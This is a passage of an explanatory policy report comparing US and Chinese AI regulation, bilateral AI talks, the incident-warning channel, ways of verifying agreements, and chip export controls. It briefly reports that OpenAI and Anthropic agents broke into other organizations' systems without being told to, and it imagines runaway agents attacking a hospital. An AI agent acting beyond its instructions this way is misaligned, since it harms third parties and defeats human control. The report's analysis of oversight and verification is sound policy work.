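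A technical document from February 2024 describes the assessment. The company writes a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, from subversion to discrimination and breaches of privacy. It tests the model on at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. The company also needs 500 questions that the model should refuse to answer and 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the first set and no more than 5 percent of the second. The limit on refusals stops a company from passing with a chatbot that avoids politics altogether. A question about the Chinese system of government, for example, should get the approved answer rather than a refusal.

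Since September 2025, China has also required companies to label AI-generated text, images, sound and video, visibly and in the file's metadata. Online platforms must check for the labels. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, is the first national legislation to address AI in such general terms. A single article promises state support for research, training data and computing power, and calls for stronger ethical rules, risk monitoring and safety supervision. In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration also proposed rules for chatbots that imitate human companions, including reminders to take a break after two hours.

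China addresses the dangers that most worry Western safety researchers mainly in guidance. The second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2025, discusses the loss of human control over AI and the use of AI to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, but no company can be punished for ignoring it. Because a model can pass a test of political content and still help criminals, this gap in binding rules may help explain why DeepSeek's models complied with malicious requests far more often than American models did in the American government tests described earlier.

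### Whether competition loosened the Chinese rules

The best evidence that it did is how the 2023 measures changed between the April draft and the final text in July. The draft required generated content to be true and accurate, which no language model can guarantee. The final text calls on companies to take effective measures to make it more accurate. The draft gave a company three months to retrain a model that had produced forbidden content, and set fines of up to 100,000 yuan. The final version dropped both, though older laws still allow penalties. The final version also exempted models that a company develops but does not offer to the public in China, and added a promise to give equal weight to development and security.

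Under the four questions used for the Cold War rules, the timing fits, because Washington had restricted chip sales to China in October 2022 and ChatGPT had startled Chinese companies a month later. The motive is less certain, because officials had reasons to go easier on AI even without an American rival. China's economy was recovering badly from the pandemic, and the government was ending a long crackdown on its technology companies. Chinese companies had also objected that parts of the draft were impossible to follow. Rivalry probably made those complaints more persuasive, because the companies could say that the United States would benefit if they stalled.

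The State Council also seems cautious about a general AI law. It listed a draft in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but left it out in 2025, and has relied instead on narrower rules, which it can change faster. Plausible reasons for the change include concern about competition and the difficulty of writing one law for a technology that was changing every few months.

Competition with the United States did not produce the core of China's AI rules. The content controls extend those the Communist Party has long placed on newspapers and websites, and the Party would want them even if no other country had AI. The labeling rules respond largely to fraud and false information at home. Despite the competition, the government also kept the assessment that had held up Baidu's ERNIE Bot for about six months, though officials made it easier to pass. By March 2025 the Cyberspace Administration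 had registered 346 generative AI services, so the assessment was no longer much of a barrier to entering the market, although each company still had to tune its models to satisfy it.

American talk of a race may also weaken people in China who want more AI regulation. Samm Sacks was at the World AI Conference in Shanghai when the White House published its action plan in July 2025. One Chinese participant told a meeting there that the plan's opening line made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. This is a single remark, but supporters of regulation in Washington face a similar difficulty, since they have to explain why China would not take advantage.

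### The two countries compared

| | United States | China |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who makes the binding rules for AI developers | Mostly the states | The national government |
| Check before a public release | Voluntary federal reviews | Security assessment and registration for services that could influence opinion |
| Main concern of the rules | Disclosure of catastrophic risks | Political content, labels and data |
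| Binding duties on catastrophic risk | Published plans and incident reports, with yearly audits in Illinois | Few, because most of the relevant text is guidance |
| Likeliest effect of rivalry | Helped to delay a federal law and to keep reviews voluntary | Softened the 2023 measures but left the assessment in place |

The Chinese government can impose or relax a legal duty quickly, without a public vote. In the United States, a rule faces many more opponents, but a state can pass one even when the president is against it, and the federal government has so far failed to stop the states. Rivalry therefore slows American law mainly at the federal level. In China, it changes how strictly the same agency writes and applies its rules.

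When David Sacks questioned whether China would do the same, Chinese companies already had to pass a government assessment before launching a chatbot. That was a heavier duty than anything in Biden's order, which required reports and test results but no approval. An American company is freer than a Chinese one to release a product that offends the government. Sacks had a better case on testing for biological weapons or loss-of-control risks, because China had no binding equivalent.

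## What Washington and Beijing have agreed on AI, and what they could verify

David Sacks asked whether China would do the same. American law cannot settle that, but an agreement with Beijing could if each side were able to check what the other was doing. Since 2024 the two governments have agreed to talk about AI, to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons and to warn each other of serious incidents, but they have not agreed to limit what either country may build.

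### From Geneva to Beijing

Officials from the two governments held their first talks on AI in Geneva on May 14, 2024. They issued no joint statement and agreed on no projects or rules, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The Americans complained about misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese complained about export controls on AI chips. The National Security Council and the State Department led the American team. The foreign ministry department that handles North America, rather than the agencies that usually negotiate on AI, led the Chinese team. Geopolitechs infers that Beijing wanted the talks largely to steady the whole relationship, while Washington wanted to manage specific risks.

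Six months later, at a summit in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The statement covers only those decisions, so AI may still help detect incoming missiles, pick targets or advise a president. A leader with a few minutes to accept or reject a computer's warning may have only formal control.

Neither country can tell from outside whether the other's nuclear launch system requires human approval. That matters less than it might, because each government has its own reasons not to let software start a nuclear war. Both give up almost nothing by following the statement, as with the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit.

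The AI talks lapsed when Trump returned to office, and the two governments argued mostly about chips. In May 2026, a month after Anthropic announced Mythos, Trump and Xi met in Beijing and agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, as a Chinese spokesperson announced in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House made no formal announcement at the time. Trump told Fox News that it was hard to put on guardrails "when we are competing with each other", but added that he wanted some. Neither government's account of the meeting explicitly mentioned technology competition, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*.

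### Two versions of the September agreement

On September 20, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that the United States and China notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent presented this as a communication channel, not a treaty. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said the talks did not cover export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. Beijing has sought to reopen those controls more consistently than any other issue.

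Xi arrived in Washington three days later, and after his visit each government published its own list of results. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American list. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the Chinese list as *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026).

| | American version | Chinese version |
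| --- | --- | --- |
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel for warnings | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Terminology | The leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | No mention of this |

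Trump prefers "super intelligence" because he thinks the word "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. But in the research literature, superintelligence means AI far more capable than any human. Under that definition, the American version would not require a warning about an ordinary chatbot that had helped someone make a pathogen. American officials use the new term for all AI, so the difference probably has no practical effect yet, but one side could later use it as an excuse not to give a warning.

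The incident channel would be useful if, for example, an American company lost control of some AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) and they broke into a Chinese hospital's computers. Beijing might take this for an attack by the US government and retaliate. Through the channel, Washington could quickly explain what had happened and give the addresses of the servers involved, so that Chinese engineers could block them. The technical details matter more than the explanation, since a government that had ordered the attack would also call it an accident.

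Neither published version defines an incident, specifies who staffs the channel or sets a deadline for sending a warning. They also don't specify what the country that receives a warning must do, or whether it may ask questions and expect answers. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, also finds it unclear which incidents would qualify and what each side would tell the other. On November 10, Bessent still described the channel as something the two sides had agreed to establish.

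Whether a channel works depends on these details. The Cold War hotline and the 2015 US–China cyber agreement both provided a direct line, but a line helps only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, China's defense minister refused a call from his American counterpart. The September summit addressed this weakness on the military side, where the two armed forces promised to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

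Trump seemed unenthusiastic about going further. On the morning of the summit he wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that China agreed (Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026)). But Xi urged safeguards at the White House the same day (The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026)), so Trump's account of China's position was at best incomplete. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said afterward that the two leaders had agreed to work together to prevent the misuse of AI (People's Daily's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026)).

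On September 29, three days after the two governments published their lists, Trump said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI because doing so would make it harder for American companies to stay ahead. KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies* also quotes him as saying the US already worked with Xi's government "in so many ways". He may have seen these statements as consistent, since a line for warnings does not govern AI.

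### What happened in Shenzhen

In The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said the next meeting, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen, would advance the new dialogue. He said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, which would be close to what Knight and Singer recommend.

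It is unclear whether the promised November round took place. Trump and Xi met on November 19, but the Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), mentions no session of the dialogue and no exchange about testing. It reports only that Xi called for more communication on AI security risks and for AI to remain under human control, and that Trump listed super intelligence, along with farm products and energy, as an area for cooperation. The two leaders may have counted their own conversation as the November round.

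Trump told NBC that he and Xi both thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that they "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he said he opposed strong regulations meant to control superintelligence and would not allow them.

Bessent described a more specific result the next day. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he says both that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that no "major military operation" should start without a human. A drone that chose and attacked a single truck by itself would break the first version of the rule but probably not the second, which is narrower. Even the first version doesn't specify how much a human must do, so an officer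 who approved a list of 100 targets in a minute would count as involved.

If China accepted either form, the Shenzhen understanding would be a real step, because it would extend the 2024 statement from nuclear weapons to other weapons. But Xiong's account contains no military agreement, and Xi's phrase about human control is very vague. Until both governments publish the same text, it is safer to treat the understanding as an American description of a conversation.

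### What moved the two sides

Trade bargaining best explains who took part in the talks. Fudan University, citing Reuters, notes that trade negotiators now coordinate most of the AI talks, unlike in 2024. Bessent put his proposal to He Lifeng, the vice premier who leads China's trade delegation, and China's Commerce Ministry described the September session as the first AI dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). AI was seventh of the eight results on China's list, between drug enforcement and two pandas for the Atlanta zoo. Both governments wanted a friendly summit. They extended their trade truce by two months and kept working on tariff cuts for $30 billion of goods, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

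But if Beijing was offering cooperation on AI in return for chips, it got nothing. On November 16, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centers abroad. Perhaps China valued a calmer relationship for its own sake, as Geopolitechs suggested in 2024.

The danger itself better explains what the two sides discussed. Bessent announced the talks in May, in the same interview in which he described Mythos as a jump in ability. Over the following months, OpenAI and Anthropic reported that their agents had broken into other organizations' systems without being told to, and KSL describes mounting pressure on the administration as a result. According to Stanciuc, the Japanese newspaper Nikkei reported before the September talks that the Americans planned to raise AI-directed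 cyberattacks and the misuse of agents. A channel for warnings is a natural response to such incidents. The two countries also met in 2024, before any comparable incidents, and agreed on nothing so specific. This comparison suggests that the danger made a difference, though the American president had also changed by the later talks.

Rivalry made the channel more valuable, because rivals are more likely than countries that trust each other to mistake an accident for an attack. Bessent said the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". Rivalry also limited the agreement, judging by Trump's explanation of why he would not go further.

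The four questions used for the Cold War rules give a mixed result. The rivalry came before all these agreements. The evidence about motive is weaker than for the space treaty because it consists mostly of interviews and press briefings, whereas historians of the treaty can now read secret memoranda from the 1960s, after waiting decades for them. Without a rivalry, the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons would have had little point. The incident channel might have been set up anyway, since friendly governments also want to hear about runaway agents, and they would probably have agreed on a fuller version more easily.

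The agreements carry no penalties and set no standard precise enough for either side to accuse the other of breaking it. The 1963 hotline didn't limit any weapon either, but within weeks the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to a test ban. Washington and Beijing have not announced an equivalent to that ban.

### Why development remains unlimited

None of these agreements slows the race. The dialogue lets officials exchange views, and the incident channel matters only after something has gone wrong. The statement on nuclear weapons, and any military rule from Shenzhen, would restrict how armed forces use AI that companies have already built. A laboratory in either country can train a model of any size, skip every safety test and release the result without breaking any of these agreements.

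Bessent gave the reason in November, when he said that human control over major operations had "nothing to do with competition" and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defense against dangerous Chinese models. The two governments can therefore agree not to do things that neither wants to do anyway. Limits on development would require them to give up something they do want, so agreement would depend on how likely each thought the other was to cheat. Verification therefore matters far more for these limits than it did for orbital bombs.

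### The price of inspection

Rivals could often save money by agreeing to build fewer weapons, but they rarely do. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Coe and Vaynman argue that the main obstacle is monitoring, which has to reveal enough to catch cheating without revealing so much that it helps an enemy. They find this trade-off in the competition among great powers between the world wars, in the Cold War, and in Iraq after the Gulf War, where inspectors looking for banned weapons could also identify targets for bombing.

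The condition from the argument about fear, (1 − p)h > g, can include the trade-off. Here p is the chance that the rival cheats, h the harm from its capability and g the gain from one's own. If s is the security that a state loses by opening itself to inspection, the state should agree only if

(1 − p)h − s > g.

More inspection raises s but lowers p, because a rival that expects to be caught is less likely to cheat. In the table, h is still 10 and g is still 6. The values of p and s are invented to show the trade-off.

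| Agreement and inspection | p | s | (1 − p)h − s | Worth signing? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Missiles, no inspection | 60% | 0 | 4 | No |
| Missiles, counting at agreed bases | 20% | 0.5 | 7.5 | Yes |
| Missiles, access to every base and factory | 5% | 4 | 5.5 | No |
| AI, no inspection | 60% | 0 | 4 | No |
| AI, visits to declared data centers | 50% | 0.5 | 4.5 | No |
| AI, access to all code and weights | 5% | 4 | 5.5 | No |

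Inspectors can learn enough to verify limits on missiles without learning too much, but in this example no level of inspection achieves both for AI. Inspectors walking through a data center would learn too little about what the chips are doing to verify compliance. Full access would let them verify it, but an inspector who could read a laboratory's code could also learn how to build its models. Much of the American lead consists of such knowledge, so the United States could lose its lead by proving that it was complying.

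China has different things to hide. Its companies already publish the weights of many of their models, so they would lose less if inspectors examined finished models. But inspectors counting chips in a Chinese data center might find Nvidia processors that Washington had forbidden China to buy.

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, explain why inspection is workable for some technologies and not others. They attribute the difference to how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how deeply it is integrated into the rest of the economy and the armed forces. If the two uses look alike, inspectors need more access to detect a violation. If the technology is deeply integrated, that access exposes secrets unrelated to the agreement. States have the most trouble designing an acceptable agreement when both problems occur together.

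An intercontinental missile rates well on both counts because it has no civilian version and is separate from ordinary industry. AI rates badly on both, since a data center may serve a bank in the morning and an intelligence agency in the afternoon, using the same chips and perhaps the same model.

One way around the first difficulty is a rule that ignores purpose. If the two countries limited every training run above a certain size, inspectors would not have to decide whether a run was military. The Acheson-Lilienthal plan similarly treated any unauthorized uranium mine as a violation, whatever its owner intended. But such a rule also restricts the civilian uses that both countries want, which raises g.

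### What inspectors could count or test

Researchers on verification have concentrated on the physical equipment that frontier AI needs, and on tests of models that a developer agrees to submit. Counting models would be hopeless, because the weights of a model with a trillion parameters can fit on a portable drive, and a thief can copy them while leaving the original in place. Missiles are large, slow to build and hard to copy. Under New START, the United States and Russia exchanged data on their missiles and could each make up to 18 inspections a year to check it.

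| What to check | What it could show | How far the method has got |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chips | How many there are and roughly where | Nvidia has built optional location software |
| Data centers | Size and power supply | Researchers already use satellite images |
| Training runs | Whether anyone exceeded a limit | Mostly research proposals |
| Finished models | Dangerous abilities and weak safeguards | The US and Britain test models regularly, without China |

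Chips are the nearest equivalent to missiles. Few factories can make the most advanced ones, so the two countries could in principle register each chip when it leaves the factory and periodically check that it is where its owner says. To check a chip's location, a trusted server sends it a message, and the chip replies with a signature that only it can produce. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If the round trip takes two milliseconds, the chip is at most 200 kilometers away, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore that quickly cannot be in China. A cheat can delay the reply to make a chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem closer.

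Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built software of this kind, which customers could choose to install. Nvidia built it in response to smuggling, not to a treaty. In July 2025, after American lawmakers proposed tracking exported chips, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips contained a back door. Beijing sees a device that reports a chip's location to an American company as a security risk, which is an example of the problem Coe and Vaynman describe.

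Features built into American chips will also reveal less about China as Huawei replaces Nvidia in Chinese data centers. Bessent said in November that China had ordered few of the H200 chips it is allowed to buy, because it was trying to develop its own. To include Huawei's chips, a shared register would need the company's cooperation, and neither side could be sure that the other had declared every chip.

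Large data centers are harder to hide. A hundred thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips, with their cooling, draw roughly 150 megawatts, enough to power a small city. Epoch AI estimates the capacity of such sites from public permits and satellite images of their cooling equipment. Like the flights that sampled the air for fallout in 1949, this method requires no permission from the other government and gives away no secrets. But satellite images cannot show whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions, and a developer might spread a prohibited training run across many smaller sites.

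Checking training runs would answer the more important question. Shavit (2023), in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed that chips occasionally record a fingerprint of the model they are working on. The developer would keep records of its training. Inspectors would pick chips at random, read the fingerprints and check that the developer's records accounted for them. They would not need to examine many chips. If a fraction f of them held evidence of a forbidden run, a random sample of n chips would find some with probability

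1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If f is 1 percent, inspecting 300 chips gives a 95 percent chance of catching the cheating, whether the country owns 100,000 chips or ten million. This assumes that the inspectors know about every chip, so the result depends on how complete the register is.

The developer must also be able to prove that its records are genuine without revealing its methods. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND report by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), describes six largely separate approaches to this, including security features in chips, monitoring devices attached to chips, and programs for whistleblowers. If several work at once, a cheat has to defeat all of them. But when the report was written, many of the devices did not exist yet or had not been seriously tested against attack. In the terms of the earlier table, a successful tool would lower p to 20 percent while keeping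 s at 0.5, which would make AI about as easy to inspect as missiles.

Even if training runs could be checked perfectly, a threshold based on computing power would need regular revision. Biden's order required developers to report training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations. Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2024 that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months. At that rate, after two years a developer could match the performance of a run at the threshold with one-eighth of the computing power, and would not have to report it.

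The most practical progress has been in model testing. The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 without an agreement with Beijing, because its weights are public. China cannot do the same with closed American models, so a shared testing scheme would require more of American companies than of Chinese ones. An American company could let Chinese experts query a model on the developer's servers without giving them the weights. To stop the company from substituting a safer model for the one it sells, both sides could record a cryptographic hash of the weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters them.

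Tests cannot find a model that the developer never submits, so they are a poor way to verify a pause. They are a reasonable way to check a promise that no company will release a model with certain dangerous abilities, because a released model is visible by definition. If the two sides do exchange testing methods at the November dialogue, they could move toward a rule of this kind without first solving the problem of secret training runs.

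### The companies in between

As Kissinger and Allison pointed out, private companies build most of the technology, and none of them signed anything in September.

Verification is possible even when private companies own the technology. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets international inspectors visit commercial chemical plants, and each government passes a law requiring its companies to cooperate. Companies can protect trade secrets during inspections, in some cases by covering equipment. But while a chemical company can usually show that it is not making nerve gas without revealing to competitors how it makes its best product, an AI laboratory may have to reveal its best product to prove compliance.

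Washington currently has less legal power than Beijing to make AI companies comply with an agreement. Under Trump's order of June 2026, the US government asks developers to submit their most advanced models voluntarily, up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. Because the government cannot require this, it would have difficulty promising China that no American company will release an untested model. Even with its greater power, Beijing would also have to discover any training run that a company kept secret.

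The incident channel has the same weakness. Washington can warn Beijing only about incidents it knows of, and a company that has lost control of its agents may prefer to fix the problem quietly. California requires companies to report incidents, but those reports go to the state, which has no channel to Beijing. A federal law requiring companies to report within hours would improve the channel more than another summit would, and Congress could pass it without China's help.

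## How a divided internet and separate supply chains affect regulation

Export controls are the clearest example of regulation that the US–China rivalry has produced. They are also one reason the two countries increasingly use different chips, data centers, software and standards. People call this a divided internet, or "splinternet", although it involves much more than websites. Common rules are harder to write when the two countries use different technology, but the split also makes some rules easier to enforce.

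### The layers of the split

| Layer | American limits | Chinese limits | How divided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chips | Export controls on advanced chips and the machines that make them | Pressure to buy Chinese chips | Heavily |
| Cloud services | Controls on remote use of American chips | Foreign providers need a Chinese partner | Heavily at home, less so abroad |
| Models | Limits in 2026 on foreign access to Anthropic's newest models | Assessment and registration before public release | In one direction, since Americans can download Chinese open-weight models |
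| Apps | A 2024 law against Chinese control of TikTok | Blocks on Google, Facebook and many others | Heavily in China |
| Data | Limits on sending Americans' sensitive data to China | Security reviews before some data leave China | Increasingly |
| Standards | A plan to export American standards along with American AI | National standards, such as one for AI labels | At an early stage |

A split could develop without either government wanting one. *Data Flows Meet Great Power Politics* (Wang, 2025) describes a security dilemma, in which each state's attempt to protect itself looks like a threat to the other. Beijing tightened its control over data. Washington saw this as a danger and tried to push Chinese companies out of the American-centered system, so China decided to build its own digital infrastructure.

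The American and Chinese systems overlap in other countries. Cory (2026) told the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission that Chinese companies have built undersea cables, data centers and 5G networks in Southeast Asia and elsewhere. He estimates that Chinese firms account for about half the value of goods sold online in the region's main economies. A business there could easily run an American model over a Chinese-built network.

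### Chip controls from 2022 to the 2026 defense bill

The first Trump administration restricted sales to particular Chinese companies, especially Huawei. In October 2022, the Biden administration restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to all of China. The rules rate a chip by its "total processing performance", which is roughly how many trillion operations it can do per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H200 does about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its score is about 16,000.

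The 2022 rule covered chips that scored at least 4,800 for processing performance and also exchanged data quickly with other chips. Nvidia then designed chips for China with slower connections, which the rule didn't cover. In 2023 the Commerce Department closed that gap by dropping the connection test and adding a measure of performance per unit of chip area. In 2024 it also restricted high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, and added another 140 Chinese and Chinese-linked organizations to its Entity List, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2026).

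In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which applied worldwide. It exempted 18 close partners, limited computing power for most other countries and required requests from China, Russia and North Korea to be denied by default. It also covered the weights of the most advanced closed American models, but not open weights. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule.

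Trump has since loosened some controls and tightened others. In December 2025 he said Nvidia could sell H200s to China in exchange for a payment to the US government (Congressional Research Service, *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips*, 2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set the terms a month later. Officials may now approve sales of chips that score up to 21,000, more than four times the 2022 threshold. For each model, a seller may ship China at most half as many chips as it ships to American customers.

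In November 2026, after reports that Chinese companies were using Nvidia's stronger Blackwell chips through data centers in Southeast Asia, the Commerce Department restricted such remote access. It also began requiring licenses for five countries from which chips seemed likely to reach China.

Congress now wants to write tighter limits into law. On December 8, House Republicans released the text of the annual defense bill, with three measures on chips:

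- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress power over exports of advanced chips.
- The Chip Security Act would make companies track their chips to prevent smuggling.
- The MATCH Act would press allies to sell China less chipmaking equipment.

Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, report that the House could vote on the bill within days. They cite Chris McGuire, a former White House official, who says negotiators softened the MATCH Act but it would still stop exports of several important tools that China can buy today.

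Rivalry is a motive for these measures, but it doesn't explain their timing well. A year earlier, Nvidia and the White House had persuaded Congress to drop a similar measure from the defense bill. The new bills had been under discussion for months, and support rose after lawmakers questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the diversion of chips to China, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). Because the rivalry existed in both years, the new smuggling scandal better explains the timing.

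### China's countermeasures

China's embassy in Washington accused the United States in July of "politicising, weaponising and ideologising" trade and science (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Beijing's strongest response has been to control exports of raw materials. China refines most of the world's rare earths, metals used in magnets for electric motors, missiles and chipmaking machines. It began requiring licences to export gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips, in 2023, and extended the requirement to several rare earths in April 2025.

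China's rare earth controls gave Beijing leverage in negotiations over American export controls. In September 2025 the Commerce Department extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by Chinese firms already on its restricted list. In October China announced that it would require licenses even for some foreign-made goods containing small amounts of its rare earths. Within weeks the two governments agreed to suspend both rules. China's countermeasure has now held off the American rule for more than a year, and the American suspension runs until January 10, 2027.

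Beijing also discourages its companies from buying American chips. In 2023 it barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying memory chips made by the American company Micron, and it later told state-funded data centers to use Chinese AI chips. Before the rule allowing sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China took effect in January 2026, David Sacks said China was "rejecting" them (Roy, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*). In the second quarter, H200 sales in China brought in less than 1 percent of Nvidia's data-center revenue, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026).

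CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* cites a forecast that Chinese suppliers will have half of China's AI chip market in 2026. According to the paper, Chinese buyers of ordinary chips are switching to local suppliers because they fear new export controls, the government is pressing them to switch, and Chinese products have improved. Beijing set out in 2014 to build a world-leading chip industry by 2030, so the controls did not start this policy. They probably sped it up, since a Chinese company that might have ignored the government's wishes now has a commercial reason to buy at home.

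### Safer AI or a slower rival

The terms for selling H200s show that the controls are meant to restrict access to powerful chips, not to regulate the models trained on them. Before each shipment, an independent American laboratory must test a sample of the chips, but only to confirm that they are no more powerful than the seller claims. The buyer must screen its customers to keep out forbidden users, but no one has to test the models those customers train. An amendment on chip controls published by the House Rules Committee (2026) likewise justifies the controls by AI's effect on "military affairs and the balance of power".

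The controls may still make AI safer as a side effect. Defenders argue that they preserve an American lead, though the United States might not use that lead to be careful. A stronger argument is that the controls could delay Chinese models that are easy to misuse. Most of the best Chinese models have open weights and, in American government tests, DeepSeek's were much easier to misuse than American models. If a shortage of chips delays such a model by six months, criminals everywhere get its abilities six months later, and software companies have six more months to find and fix flaws with the help of stronger closed models. The delay would help even if the US government cares only about winning, but the benefit ends when the model is released.

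A company without enough chips to serve millions of customers can publish its model's weights and let others run the model. If that is why Chinese companies favor publishing weights, which is uncertain, export controls on chips delayed their models but also made them much harder to recall.

Defenders see gaps in the export controls as a reason to tighten them. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, complains that the Netherlands and Japan have not fully matched American limits, so advanced Chinese factories still get tools, parts and servicing. It wants restrictions on China as a whole, as well as on all advanced Chinese factories and toolmakers. The Dutch government, whose company ASML makes some of these tools, has objected to the MATCH Act.

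Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, thinks the whole approach was a mistake. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, written in 2025, he traces it to "compute governance", the idea of making AI safer by controlling access to computing power. Supporters first worried about misuse by anyone, including terrorists. In Washington the idea turned into a policy against one country. His main objections are:

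- The controls have cost chip companies and their suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars, which leaves less for research, and have provoked China's limits on minerals.
- China's leading AI companies are civilian, and no government would let its military send sensitive data to foreign data centers.
- If Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI with chips made in Taiwan, it might act against the island.
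- No worldwide safety rules are possible without China, and the controls keep China out. American blacklists already make it harder for some leading Chinese AI organizations to attend international conferences.

His argument about military use is weak where models have open weights, because an army can download a civilian company's model without any ties to the company. It is stronger against the fear that Chinese forces would run secret work in a Malaysian data center, but a company could still train a model there and take it back to China. The danger to Taiwan is plausible, though it comes from the race to AGI as much as from export controls. Even if the United States sold China every chip it wanted, Beijing could still fear that an American company would reach AGI first.

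He said American policy had blocked an international regime of safety rules and would continue to. Later, in September 2026, the two governments agreed on the incident channel even though chip controls were not part of the talks. The controls therefore did not prevent a modest agreement, but they may well have prevented a better one, because a government that feels encircled has less reason to let inspectors into its laboratories.

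Triolo suggests building trust by easing controls on chips used to run finished models. Washington did something similar with the H200, but China bought so few that the sales provide little evidence about whether selling chips leads to cooperation on safety.

Trump's willingness to bargain also makes the controls look less like safety rules. If a chip were too dangerous for China to have, a payment to the US Treasury would not make it safe. The administration argued, through Bureau of Industry and Security chief Jeffrey Kessler, that the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

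### How separate systems could harm common rules

Labels for AI-generated pictures are a small example of incompatible standards. Chinese law requires a label in the file's metadata, in a format set by a national standard. Many Western companies use a different format, called Content Credentials. A platform that reads only one format will miss labels in the other. Engineers could fix this in weeks by making platforms read both. Reconciling two tests for biological risk would take much longer, because each government would have to explain what it thinks makes a model dangerous.

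A split also leaves each side knowing less about the other. The Quincy Institute warns that the United States would lose its view of frontier research if it cut scientific ties with China. China currently has the greater difficulty studying finished models, because its experts cannot download closed American ones. American experts would face the same difficulty if Chinese companies stopped publishing their models' weights.

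Information about failures may also stop crossing the border. Security companies detect new attacks partly by collecting telemetry (automatic reports from customers' machines). Geopolitechs' *Recent U.S. 'data decoupling' rules stirs public debate in China* includes a warning that American limits on data transfers could encourage other countries to keep their data at home, and that limits on telemetry would weaken American security companies. The incident channel is meant for serious events, so it would not carry the thousands of minor failures that engineers usually learn from.

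Third countries might choose the system whose suppliers set fewer conditions. Jeffrey Wu, a Hong Kong venture investor, feared in the South China Morning Post's *AI* that companies would similarly move to the countries with the loosest AI laws. The AI Diffusion Rule put most countries in its middle group, and some of them objected. American industry groups now make a related argument against the Chip Security Act, that tracking would make foreign customers distrust American products. These groups have an obvious interest in avoiding the burden, but a buyer could reasonably dislike a chip that reports its location to Washington.

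For now, few buyers who dislike American terms can switch to Huawei, because it makes far fewer chips than Nvidia. China's open-weight models are a more immediate alternative, since a ministry can download one today and run it without accepting any American terms.

### How they could help

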